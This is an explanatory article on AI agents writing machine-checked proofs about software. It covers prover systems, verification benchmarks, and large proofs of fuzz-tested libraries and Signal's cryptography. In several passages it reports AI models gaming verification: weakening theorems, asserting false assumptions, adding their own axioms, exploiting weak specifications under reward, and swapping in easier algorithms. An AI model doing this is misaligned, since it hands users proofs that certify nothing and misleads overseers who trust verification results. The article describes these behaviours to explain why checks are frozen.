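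An AI agent drafts the proof, Lean reports which steps fail and what remains to be shown, and the agent revises the draft in response. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described the same loop in 2025 and suggested that it works because Lean's strictness, though tiresome for people, gives an agent detailed feedback.

If the theorem is too hard to prove directly, the agent splits it into lemmas and gives them to subagents. Each subagent has its own copy of the project and can create further subagents. A subagent may fail dozens of times before it proves its lemma, but it returns only the proved lemma, so the failures do not fill the first agent's limited working memory. Up to 64 subagents work at once, and the hardest proofs used more than 300 in total. The agents also have a tool that tries many tactics in parallel and returns only one that works.

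Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, give a simple example of such a split. A program receives a list in which one number appears once and every other number appears twice, and it has to return the number that appears once. For the list 4, 7, 4, it returns 7. The proof needs two lemmas:

- Picking out every copy of the returned number gives a list with one entry.
- Picking out every copy of any other number in the list gives two entries.

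Models often propose splits that do not help. The lemmas may be false, they may not add up to the theorem, or they may be as hard to prove as the theorem itself. Li and colleagues' system therefore requires a Lean proof that the lemmas together imply the theorem, and it tests each lemma on random inputs. If a split passes, the system scores it by counting logical and program operators. Let d(G) be the count for the theorem and d(L) the count for the largest lemma. The score is roughly

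1 − d(L)/d(G).

In the example, the theorem has 18 operators and the lemmas have 7 and 8, so the score is 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56. Lean rejected between 45% and 59% of the proposed splits because the model had not shown that the lemmas implied the theorem. Even so, when Li and colleagues applied their splitting method to an existing model without retraining it, the model's success rate on one benchmark rose from 20.1% to 44.9%.

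### Why the statement has to stay fixed

EasyProver may change only the proof, not the theorem or anything above it in the file. When an agent reports success, a separate program recompiles the file and accepts the proof only if it has no gaps and uses only approved axioms.

Suppose an agent has to prove that a function returns a sorted list with the same entries as its input. If the agent could edit the theorem, it might weaken it to the claim that the function returns a list. The kernel would accept a one-line proof of that claim, but the proof wouldn't show whether the function sorts anything.

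In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) list several tricks of this kind that they had to block. A model could replace the required result with "true", which any program satisfies. It could also tell the verifier to assume something false, from which every statement follows.

If a theorem is false, an agent could search for a proof forever. EasyProver therefore counts a task as resolved if the final check accepts either a proof of the theorem or a proof that it is false.

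Freezing a statement does not help if it is too weak. Tan trained a model to write Dafny programs and rewarded it whenever the verifier accepted one. The model's success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because it learned to exploit specifications that did not require the intended program. Tan then removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the model see the verifier's error messages during training. With these changes, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

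### From Baldur to EasyProver

In 2023, Emily First and colleagues presented Baldur, which used a language model to write a whole proof at once and then repair it. Some earlier systems had chosen one proof step at a time.

DafnyBench followed in 2024 with 782 tasks in which a model must add the annotations, such as loop invariants, that a Dafny program needs to pass verification. The best model solved 68% of them in June 2024. By September 2025, according to Bursuc and colleagues, the best model solved 89%, and 96% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the models they tried.

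One benchmark tests vericoding, in which a model writes both a program and its proof from a formal specification. Counting a task as solved if any of nine models succeeded, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively.

Some of the gap between languages could have come from differences in the tasks. In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed this problem by writing matching specifications for 77 textbook algorithms in all three languages. Gemini 3 Flash still succeeded on 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and only 7.8% in Lean, where the model has to supply much more of the proof itself. A success rate in one language is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, even if the basic difficulties are largely the same in every language, as the Lean benchmark paper *VERINA*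 (2025) argues.

EasyProver has since solved most of these benchmarks in Lean, the language in which models used to do worst.

| Benchmark | Earlier results | EasyProver, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA: 189 introductory programming tasks | 4.9% in 2025; 68.8% for Li and colleagues' system | All 189 resolved |
| NTP4VC: 600 proof obligations from industrial projects | About 2% in January 2026 | 597 resolved: 588 proofs and 9 refutations |
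| ALGOVERI: 77 textbook algorithms | 7.8% for Gemini 3 Flash; 62.3% for Li and colleagues' system | All 77 resolved |

The comparison makes EasyProver look slightly better than it is. The earlier figures count only proofs, the systems had different amounts of time and computing power, and Gemini 3 Flash had to write the algorithms as well as prove them correct. These differences are too small to explain a rise from 2% to 99.5% in nine months on NTP4VC. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions*, the paper that introduced that benchmark, attributed the low scores to the length and deep nesting of the statements, which made them unlike competition mathematics.

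The cause of the improvement is less clear. Ganguly and colleagues did not test Fable 5 with Lean alone, without the rest of their system, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from the subagents and how much from a better model.

### Why AEGIS is harder

EasyProver had solved nearly all the problems in the existing benchmarks, so the same team built a harder benchmark called AEGIS. An AI agent wrote Rust solutions to programming puzzles from the website LeetCode, and a tool called Aeneas translated them into Lean. The team ran both versions on the same inputs and kept the 2,045 of 2,356 programs whose outputs matched. Another agent then wrote 11,533 statements about these programs.

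The team sampled 2,000 statements that were meant to be true and gave EasyProver 30 minutes for each. EasyProver proved 1,054 of them (52.7%), including two thirds of those about puzzles that LeetCode rates as easy but only 37.6% of those about hard ones. It refuted none of the other 946. Some of these may still be false, because an AI wrote the statements and the team had screened them only with random tests.

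The programs are short, but the translation preserves details that a mathematical description would leave out. Numbers have a fixed width, so every addition needs a proof that the sum fits, as the midpoint calculation in binary search did. Any step that could overflow, divide by zero or read outside an array returns either a value or a failure, and the proof has to rule out the failure.

Loops and changes to memory add more work. Each loop becomes a separate function that takes every changing variable as an input, and the prover has to find an invariant for it. Lean's functions cannot change an array in place, so a program that writes to one entry becomes a function that builds a new array. The proof must then show that the new array has the right length and that later reads are still safe.

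One of the Rust programs has 67 lines. It sorts the entries at even positions into ascending order and those at odd positions into descending order. The theorem does not even say that the result is sorted, only that the program finishes without an error and returns as many entries as it received. EasyProver still had to keep track of two temporary lists. After the program has read i entries, the lists contain

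(i + 1)/2 and i/2

entries, both rounded down. After five entries, for example, they contain three and two. Without these counts, the proof could not rule out that the last loop reads past the end of a list. The complete proof file has 336 lines, five times as many as the program.

EasyProver failed to prove a similar statement, that a program for merge sort (a standard sorting algorithm) always finishes without an error. The program has only 66 lines, but its translation has eight loops, and the positions they track depend on each other.

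### Projects with many parts

A real program consists of many functions that rely on each other. In *Vero*, published in August 2026, Ye, Lou and colleagues tested whether agents can handle such programs. Their benchmark contains 43 projects based on existing software, including smart contracts, distributed systems and widely used Python libraries. They translated the projects into Lean and wrote 2,705 formal statements specifying what 743 functions had to do, which the agents could not change.

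In the main test, agents had 90 minutes per project to write the functions and prove every statement. In a second test, they received finished functions and only had to write the proofs.

| Model and effort setting | Projects completed, code and proofs | Projects completed, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, very high | 8 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 2 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
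| Claude Sonnet 5, very high | 2 of 43 | 2 of 43 |

On ten projects, every model failed in both tests. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, so the scores probably understate what AI can do in December 2026.

In the main test, the best agent proved 87.3% of the individual statements. A project has 63 statements on average. If each one had an independent 87.3% chance of success, the chance of completing an average project would be

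0.873⁶³ ≈ 0.0002,

or about one in 5,000. The agent completed 27 of 43, so its failures must have been concentrated in a few projects. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern when they examined the failures. The unproved statements in a project usually depended on a few shared invariants that the agent had not found. Nine of the 16 unfinished projects still had more than ten unproved statements.

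In 80 of the 82 attempts that completed a project, across all models and both tests, the agent used at least one lemma to prove two or more statements. In the main test, the other agents proved 84% of the statements that the best agent had proved without lemmas, but only 51% of those for which it had needed a chain of four or more lemmas, each building on the one before.

In 14% of the best agent's failures, Ye and colleagues rejected the attempt because the agent had tried to get around the rules, for example by adding its own axiom.

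Agents that write their own code can also make a proof easier by choosing a simpler algorithm. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced an efficient method with a slower one that was easier to verify. When they could write their own code, the agents proved all 250 statements, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code. The slower programs still met the specifications, which did not mention speed.

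In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents start from an existing program, write a faster one and prove the two equivalent. The existing program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one. A developer could therefore have an agent verify a slow, simple version first and then speed it up.

### Passing tests and producing proofs

Most benchmarks for AI programming only check whether a program passes a set of tests. Suppose a bug affects a share ε of all inputs, and somebody tests k inputs chosen at random. The chance that every test misses the bug is

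(1 − ε)ᵏ.

A bug that affects one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 tests. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues use this calculation in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* to argue that benchmarks should also require proofs.

The team, most of whom work at Stanford University, had two models write programs for VERINA's specifications. If a program passed VERINA's tests, the model that wrote it had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and then up to 50 to prove it incorrect.

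| Result on VERINA's 189 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and proved correct | 29 | 35 |
| Passed the tests, neither proved nor refuted | 113 | 101 |
| Failed a test | 10 | 8 |
| Did not compile | 37 | 45 |

On a second benchmark of 153 tasks, each model proved only one of its programs correct.

The experiment measured how often a model could back up its own program with a proof, so the large middle group does not show that the tests missed many bugs. The models proved none of these programs wrong, and Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most are probably correct. EasyProver's later result on VERINA suggests that the proofs were missing mainly because the provers were weak, though EasyProver was given fixed programs, while the two models had to write their own.

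Larger software provides better evidence of missed bugs. Amrollahi and colleagues examined six bugs that the tests of widely used Python libraries had missed. One was in SymPy, a mathematics library, in a function that lists the ways to rearrange a sequence so that no entry keeps its place. The function compared each rearrangement with the sorted sequence instead of the original, so for the sequence 1, 0, it accepted 1, 0, in which nothing has moved. A one-line specification rules out this error.

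*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) studied AI-written repairs for 500 reported problems in real Python projects. About a quarter of the repairs that passed every test were still wrong for some input. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share of problems it solved from 85% to 95%. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one.

The proofs in that study cover only a translation of the new or changed code. Ma and colleagues use axioms to describe the existing functions that this code calls, and they test the axioms on random inputs but do not prove them. The axioms make proofs about large projects manageable, but a wrong one could make a faulty repair look correct.

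### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of the tasks are small. Even in Vero, the best agent typically wrote about 65 lines of code per project, along with more than 1,000 lines of proof. Vero contains no concurrent programs (programs whose parts run at the same time and can interfere with each other). AEGIS excludes programs that keep information between calls, as a database does. Neither measures how well agents repair old proofs after the software changes.

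Models may also have seen some of the problems during training. Anthropic has not published the cutoff date for Fable 5's training data, so Ganguly and colleagues cannot rule this out for the competition mathematics they also used to test EasyProver. A memorised proof is still valid, but a high score based on memorised proofs is weaker evidence of how the system will do on new code. This is less of a problem for AEGIS and Vero because their Lean statements and proofs were new, although the puzzles and software behind them were public.

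The benchmarks also supply the definitions and theorems, which somebody has to write in a real project. Galois' 2025 account lists five tasks in a formalization: working out the concepts, expressing them in Lean, splitting up theorems, proving them and finding out why something failed. The most serious errors were misunderstandings that Lean could not detect, and the author thought the project had probably taken longer with AI than it would have by hand. Agents are much better at proving now, but a high score on ready-made theorems doesn't show that they have improved as much at choosing definitions.

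### Would more computing power close the gap?

More search has helped so far. Li and colleagues' system proved 29% of VERINA's tasks with one run and 69% with 32 runs. In Vero, GPT-5.5 completed two projects at medium effort and 27 at the highest setting, with the same time limit.

Extra time alone helped less, as GPT-5.5 at the highest setting had already completed 25 of its 27 projects after 45 of the 90 minutes. Agents usually settled on their code early and spent the rest of the time on the proofs, even when different code might have been easier to verify. How a system organises its search also matters. In a small trial, Tan raised one model's success rate from 46% to 69% by splitting up proofs and revising them more systematically.

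None of these results reveals a type of true statement about programs that AI can't prove. The hard cases require more invariants and longer chains of lemmas, which human experts also have to find. Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than six million lines of Lean about Signal's cryptography, so length alone is not a barrier when a project has enough resources. For sequential programs with a fixed specification, it therefore looks like closing the remaining gap will mostly take better search and more computing power. There is much less evidence for concurrent programs.

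## What have AI-written proofs shown about widely used software?

In October and November 2026, two companies announced large AI-written proofs about widely used software. Anthropic, working with the verification company Theorem, proved that test programs for 123 open-source libraries never crash under stated conditions. Google DeepMind proved that the cryptographic library inside the messaging app Signal protects messages, also under stated conditions. Both projects analysed binaries, which are programs compiled into the instructions a processor carries out.

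| | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 test programs for 123 libraries | Protocol code in libsignal, Signal's library |
| Property | No crash, memory error or failed assertion for any input under 64 MB | Secrecy and authentication, including after some thefts of keys |
| Machine model | RISC-V processor, Linux, one thread, fixed memory | 64-bit Arm processor, Linux |
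| Proof | About 180 million lines of Rocq | About 6.5 million lines of Lean |
| Time | A few weeks | Four weeks |
| New bugs | Hundreds | None |

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that the standard defences no longer suffice. One of those defences is fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this continuously for open-source software. Each fuzz test is a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some of a library's functions. It may also contain assertions, which stop the program if a condition is false.

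These tests gave Anthropic and Theorem a ready-made source of specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they expressed the expected outcome of each test as a property of a compiled program. If P is the compiled test, the theorem is roughly:

for every input x shorter than 64 MB, P exits normally when given x.

A crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion on any such input would make the theorem false. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

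An attempted proof can expose a bug, as an invented example shows. A library reads a number L from a file and copies L bytes, plus 8 of its own, into a space that holds 1,000. It first checks that L + 8 ≤ 1,000, but with unsigned 32-bit numbers, L = 4,294,967,290 makes the sum wrap around to 2. The check passes, and the program writes far past the end of the space. Only eight of the 4.3 billion possible values cause this, so a fuzzer that picked L at random would need more than 500 million attempts on average, although good fuzzers try extreme values on purpose. A proof has to establish that L is at most 992 whenever the check passes. Since this is false, the attempt fails at exactly the faulty step. Changing the check to L ≤ 992 removes the bug and allows the proof to succeed.

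Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 750,000 per test program. People had already done much of the specification work when they wrote the fuzz tests, so nobody had to write 239 specifications from scratch.

According to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, Claude found hundreds of hidden bugs. One was a counter that could drop below zero and wrap around, which could make a decompression program write outside its memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of working memory. Fuzzers rarely find bugs like this because they rely on running many small inputs quickly. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. It repaired bugs itself and wrote new proofs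 for the repaired programs.

### What a no-crash theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only what the test program does with the library, so functions that no test calls have no guarantee. The strength of each guarantee depends on how much the test asserts. If a test decodes an image and discards the result, a decoder that turned every file into a black square would satisfy the theorem. If a test compresses data, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, the theorem also establishes that the data survive the round trip.

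The machine model also limits what the proofs show. Claude analysed RISC-V versions of the software, which few people run because most phones have Arm processors and most desktop computers have Arm or x86 ones. Even if the source code is the same, a compiler produces different instructions for each processor, and some libraries contain separate hand-written code for each. The model also assumes a single thread, so the proofs can't rule out faults that occur when two parts of a program run at the same time.

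Some of the theorems apply only to repaired code, so they don't help people who still use an older release. Claude also found no proof for some test programs, so 239 is a count of successes, not a success rate. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those programs, the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and parts of the trusted base. It has invited others to check the work, which matters because Anthropic sells the model whose abilities the project demonstrates.

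A program can also break a rule it is supposed to follow without crashing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment on these logic bugs. Researchers took 21 known bugs from four projects, including the database SQLite, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. They tried several methods, sometimes telling the model which rule the code should follow.

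| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with help from the model | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The researchers deliberately chose logic bugs, so fuzzing's poor result is unsurprising. The models may also have memorized some of the older bugs during training. Still, having the rule made a large difference to the two methods that rely on reasoning, and a formal proof can't begin without such a rule. A theorem based on a fuzz test contains the rule only if somebody wrote it into an assertion.

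Logic bugs can be as serious as crashes. In the same research, code review found a flaw in Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that checks other software before letting it run. The flaw could have let the chip run firmware that had not passed the check. A proof that the code never crashes would not have ruled this out, because it could happen without a crash.

### What Signal's protocol has to do

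Google DeepMind's project started from security goals instead of tests and covered two parts of Signal's protocol. PQXDH lets two people agree on a shared secret even if one of them is offline, because that person has already left the necessary information on a server. The Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys during the conversation to limit the damage if somebody steals one.

A simplified version shows why both old and new messages need protection. Suppose each message has its own key, calculated from the one before by a function H that is practically impossible to reverse:

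kₙ₊₁ = H(kₙ).

A thief who steals k₅ can't work backwards to k₄, so earlier messages stay secret. But the thief can calculate k₆, k₇ and every later key. To prevent this, the two devices regularly agree on a fresh secret s and mix it in:

kₙ₊₁ = H(kₙ, s).

A thief who no longer has access to either device doesn't know s and can't follow the conversation any further. If the thief still has access, the fresh secret gives no protection. Libnanews' *Signal* points out that Signal's documentation makes this distinction too.

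### The two layers of AlphaProof Code

DeepMind calls its system AlphaProof Code. *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (Tom's Hardware) describes how a team worked with agents based on the model Gemini 4 Carbon. The team first set the scope and wrote instructions for agents with different jobs, such as writing specifications, proving theorems and coordinating the others. Agents then defined in Lean how the processor's instructions, registers and memory work, and how Linux runs a program. After that, the team and its agents wrote specifications for Signal's code.

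The proof has two layers:

- **Protocol goals.** About 1.2 million lines of Lean deal with the mathematical reasoning behind the protocol, including why it keeps messages secret.
- **Machine instructions.** About 5.3 million lines establish that the instructions in the binary do what the specification requires.

Together, the layers imply that the binary has the security properties. If only the protocol layer were verified, a programmer could still have implemented a secure design wrongly, for example by using the same key twice. The binary could also faithfully carry out an insecure design if only the instruction layer were verified. The specification in the middle has to be precise too, or code that meets it could leak a secret, as in the earlier PIN example.

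People had to review every specification and look again at the parts of the finished work that the agents had marked. These parts made up 1% of the codebase, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). If that means 1% of all 6.5 million lines, it comes to about 65,000 lines.

Libnanews reports that the proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description, which people have to trust. There are 250 lines of proof for each of those lines. At 50 lines an hour, the made-up rate used earlier for reading specifications, one person would need 520 hours, or 13 working weeks, to read all 26,000 lines. A small team could do it in a month. Tom's Hardware quotes the DeepMind researchers as writing that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications".

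### Two old bugs as a test

A proof of security means little if the specification is so weak that insecure code also passes. To test for this, the researchers made a separate copy of the code and restored two bugs that Signal had already fixed. ETV Bharat reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure.

Proving the buggy code insecure establishes that the specification excludes these two faults. A failed attempt to prove the code secure would be weaker evidence, since the prover might not have been good enough. The test can't show how many other faults the specification would exclude. The researchers also knew both bugs in advance, so they could have made sure that the specification covered them.

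The project found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal it verified, probably in part because experts had already examined them closely. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes how the company, which specialises in verified cryptography, helped Signal analyse and improve PQXDH after its publication in 2023. Cryspen later worked with Signal on SPQR, a newer part of the protocol, from the start of its design. Anthropic and Theorem covered 123 libraries, many of which had probably never been examined so closely.

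The earlier work also makes the four weeks harder to interpret. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the Signal Foundation's earlier verification helped DeepMind move faster, so a team that started with an undocumented protocol would need longer. Even so, Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said previous verification had focused on smaller portions of the code. The article also reports that DeepMind has not disclosed the cost.

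### What the Signal proof does not cover

The theorem covers one library compiled for Linux on a 64-bit Arm processor. An iPhone doesn't run Linux, so it needs a different binary. The proof also doesn't cover the rest of the Signal app. If an attacker added code to the app to copy messages once they are readable, an example given by Tom's Hardware, the cryptographic library would still work exactly as proved.

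The protocol layer of the result may well be relevant to the design of WhatsApp, which uses the same protocol. Some headlines extended the result to WhatsApp, but the instruction layer covers only the libsignal binary that DeepMind analysed. Another company's app could use a sound protocol and still handle its keys badly.

The proof assumes that each of the library's basic cryptographic operations meets a contract, such as "this function encrypts data securely", and from this proves that the protocol built from them is secure. If the code for one of these operations contains an error, its contract is false and the protocol may be insecure despite the proof.

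Proofs about the code cannot remove the protocol's own limits. PQXDH is meant to protect messages from someone who records them now and decrypts them years later with a quantum computer. But the two people still rely on an older kind of cryptography to confirm each other's identity (mutual authentication), so someone who already had a powerful quantum computer during the exchange might be able to impersonate one of them.

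### Signal Shot

*Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes another effort to verify Signal, besides DeepMind's. In April 2026, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO announced Signal Shot, a public challenge to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust code in Lean, at a workshop in Paris. The plan is to translate the code with Aeneas, so the proofs will be about source code.

The physicist Max Tegmark presented the foundation's approach at the workshop. In his slides, people write specifications, AI agents write proofs, and Lean checks the proofs. People also review the proofs to make sure they are readable, easy to maintain and fast to check. DeepMind's agents produced far more proof than people could review this way.

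The Beneficial AI Foundation's *PQXDH in Lean*, an undated web page, marks the main security theorem for PQXDH as incomplete. The theorem lists five properties the protocol should have against an attacker who can read, block, change or invent any message on the network but can't break the encryption itself. One is that someone who steals a person's long-term key must not be able to pose as somebody else to that person.

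The Beneficial AI Foundation has also worked on one of the building blocks that DeepMind's proof assumes is correct. Its *Formally Verifying* describes the effort to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that Signal uses and that handles the arithmetic behind many encryption keys. An AI system called CryptoProver has since built a new proof of the library without changing its executable code, according to *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026). CryptoProver needed only hours once people had supplied the contracts and a set of trusted mathematical facts.

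These results could eventually fill the gap in DeepMind's proof, but they can't be plugged in directly because they concern Rust source code and use the verifier Verus, while DeepMind's proof is about compiled code and uses Lean. Somebody would still have to prove that the compiled arithmetic meets the contract DeepMind assumed. DeepMind is publishing its specifications and proofs, so Signal Shot may be able to reuse some of them.

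### Why prove binaries?

Even when source code has been proved correct, the compiler can undo what the programmer intended. Signal's protection of old messages, for example, depends on deleting old keys. A program may delete a key by overwriting it with zeros, but an optimising compiler can remove that step because the program never reads that memory again and its output stays the same. A proof about the source would show that the key is gone, even though the compiled program leaves it in memory, where an attacker could find it. An attempt to prove that the binary deletes the key would fail and reveal the problem.

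The security company Zellic gives two further reasons for working on binaries. Leip (2026) argues in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that people need to trust a smaller model than they would with source code, where full coverage requires an exact definition of the whole programming language as well as trust in the compiler. The same method also works for programs in many languages, including handwritten machine code, which is a considerable advantage for a project like Anthropic's that deals with many libraries at once.

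Proofs about source code can leave out hand-written and specially optimised code. CryptoProver also verified a Rust implementation of ChaCha20, a widely used encryption method. The proof covers the portable version but not the faster versions, which use vector instructions to handle several numbers at once. A computer that has these instructions may run an unverified version. A proof about a binary can cover whichever instructions the file contains.

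Zellic and its partner V12 have taken on a harder processor family than Anthropic or DeepMind did. The basic RISC-V instruction set has about 40 instructions, while x86 has many hundreds, with a long history of special cases. But many servers and desktop computers use x86. In October 2026, the two teams released a proof about the complete run of a Linux program on a 64-bit x86 processor, which they believe is the first of its kind to be published. The program includes its own copy of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, so the proof also has to account for glibc code that the programmer didn't write. Frontier AI models did the work under expert guidance. Zellic presents the proof as the start of a framework for verifying other programs, so for now it matters mainly because it makes x86 binaries a realistic target for verification.

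### What source proofs do better

Microsoft chose to verify source code in SymCrypt, its cryptographic library for Windows and Azure Linux. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports complete proofs for the ML-KEM and SHA-3 code that test versions of Windows already use. ML-KEM is a post-quantum method for agreeing on a key, and SHA-3 computes short fingerprints of data. Like Signal Shot, the project uses Aeneas and Lean. Users have to trust the Rust compiler and the translation into Lean, which they would not have to do if the proofs covered the compiled binary.

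In return, the proofs are much smaller. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that agents wrote about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof for Rust cryptography, or about 25 lines per theorem. The longest proof has 1,100 lines. Verification cost a few dollars per line of Rust, or a few thousand dollars per 1,000 lines. At seL4's rate of half a person-day per line, 1,000 lines would take 500 person-days.

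These proofs aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because they establish different properties of different programs. But a large difference is unsurprising. Source code has named variables, types and functions that a proof can refer to. A compiler discards much of this structure, so a proof about a binary must track which register or memory address holds each value after every instruction.

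Source proofs also remain valid when the compiler or processor changes, as long as the compiler works correctly. A binary proof, such as the one for seL4's machine code, applies only to one exact file. If Signal's developers recompile the library with a newer compiler, some of the 5.3 million lines may no longer apply. Source proofs need repair only when the code changes, and those repairs may be manageable. A 2026 presentation by Lean's developers describes SymCrypt's proofs as adapting when the code is rewritten, and quotes Son Ho of the SymCrypt team: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

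Agents may also make binary proofs easy to repair. Claude had to write new proofs after patching libraries for Anthropic and Theorem, so it can already handle at least some changes. Keeping a proof valid through years of regular releases would be a harder test, and both projects are only weeks old.

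## Who checks that the specification says the right thing?

No proof checker can establish that a formal specification matches what people meant. A specification is right if it allows exactly the input-output pairs that the user would accept. If it allows pairs the user would reject, a wrong program can pass verification, and if it excludes pairs the user would accept, a correct program can fail.

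Software can often compare the formal specification F with another formal specification. But as Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, it can't compare F with the user's intention I, because only the user knows I. If the user wrote I down formally, somebody would still have to check that the written version matched the intention. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between informal requirements and a program's precise behaviour the "intent gap", and argues that AI-generated code makes it a much bigger problem.

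### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts numbers from smallest to largest but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no entries in the wrong order.

The author could add that the output must contain the same set of elements as the input. This rules out the empty list for any input that isn't empty. But a set ignores repetition, so the program may still turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. To prevent this, the specification must require each element to occur equally often in the input and the output. This rules out [1, 3], which contains 3 only once.

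| Specification | Outputs it allows for [3, 1, 3], among others |
|---|---|
| In order | [ ], [1, 3], [1, 1, 3], [1, 3, 3] |
| In order, same set of elements | [1, 3], [1, 1, 3], [1, 3, 3] |
| In order, each element equally often | [1, 3, 3] only |

For a list of numbers, the last specification allows exactly one output for each input. If the list contains people's records and the program sorts them by age, two people of the same age can appear in either order. The user may not care, or may have wanted them to stay in their original order, and a reader can't tell which from the formal statement.

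### Faults in a benchmark's specifications

CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. A model writes its own specification from the English and has to prove it equivalent to the reference. It then writes a program and has to prove that the program meets the reference.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER with three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. When an agent couldn't prove two specifications equivalent, it could report that one of them was wrong or that both were reasonable readings of the English. It had to support its verdict with an argument or a counterexample.

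The audit found faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. One more problem had a faulty supporting definition, which left 80 sound problems. Claude wrote an arguably valid specification for 98.8% of all 161 problems in at least one of its runs. CLEVER's own scoring accepted Claude's specification for only 65 of the 80 sound problems (81.3%). The 98.8% figure is less certain than the number of faults because it depends on the agent's own judgment, which Sosso and colleagues inspected but the CLEVER team did not review.

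Two of the faults closely resemble the sorting example. One reference accepts an empty output, and another lets a program drop duplicates. A third describes decrypting a message when the task is to encrypt it, and a fourth picks the smallest prime number instead of the largest.

In 48 of the 80 cases, the fault was at least partly a slip in writing Lean. The most common slip was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". Suppose a program has to handle only text made up of letters. The specification "if the text contains only letters, the output is correct" places no requirement on other text. The specification "the text contains only letters and the output is correct" is false for the text "7" whatever the program does, so no program can meet it for every input.

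A successful proof is poor evidence that the specification is right. Trying to prove programs correct revealed only about half of the faults in the specifications. On 34 of the 81 flawed problems, Claude wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification. This happened most often when the fault weakened the specification.

### What Succinct announced and what the proofs covered

Succinct's SP1 Hypercube, a virtual machine that uses the RISC-V instruction set, runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the security company Nethermind had used Lean to verify 62 of the machine's instructions against the official RISC-V specification.

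The Ethereum Foundation later published a comparison of this claim with the Lean files. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) counted complete and correct proofs for 51 instructions.

| Instructions | Announced | Proved | What was wrong with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem had contradictory assumptions |
| Jumps and other control flow | 10 | 7 | Two had no theorem; one theorem excluded valid inputs |
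| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six proofs were unfinished, four of them with the wrong specification; one had no theorem |

The contradictory assumptions came from a copying error. One required a table entry to be 0, and the other required the same entry to be 1. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the proof even though it established nothing. SP1 had implemented the instruction correctly, and the intended theorem was easy to prove once somebody removed the error.

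The four wrong specifications were for instructions that load two or four bytes from memory. The theorems compared these instructions with one that loads a single byte, so finishing the proofs would not have verified the instructions.

The theorem that excluded valid inputs hid a bug in SP1. The instruction JALR adds two numbers, clears the lowest bit of the sum and jumps to the resulting address. If the sum is 1,001, it should jump to address 1,000. SP1 did not clear the bit and required the sum itself to be divisible by 4, so its prover crashed on such inputs. The theorem assumed that the sum was divisible by 4, so it did not cover the inputs that caused the crash.

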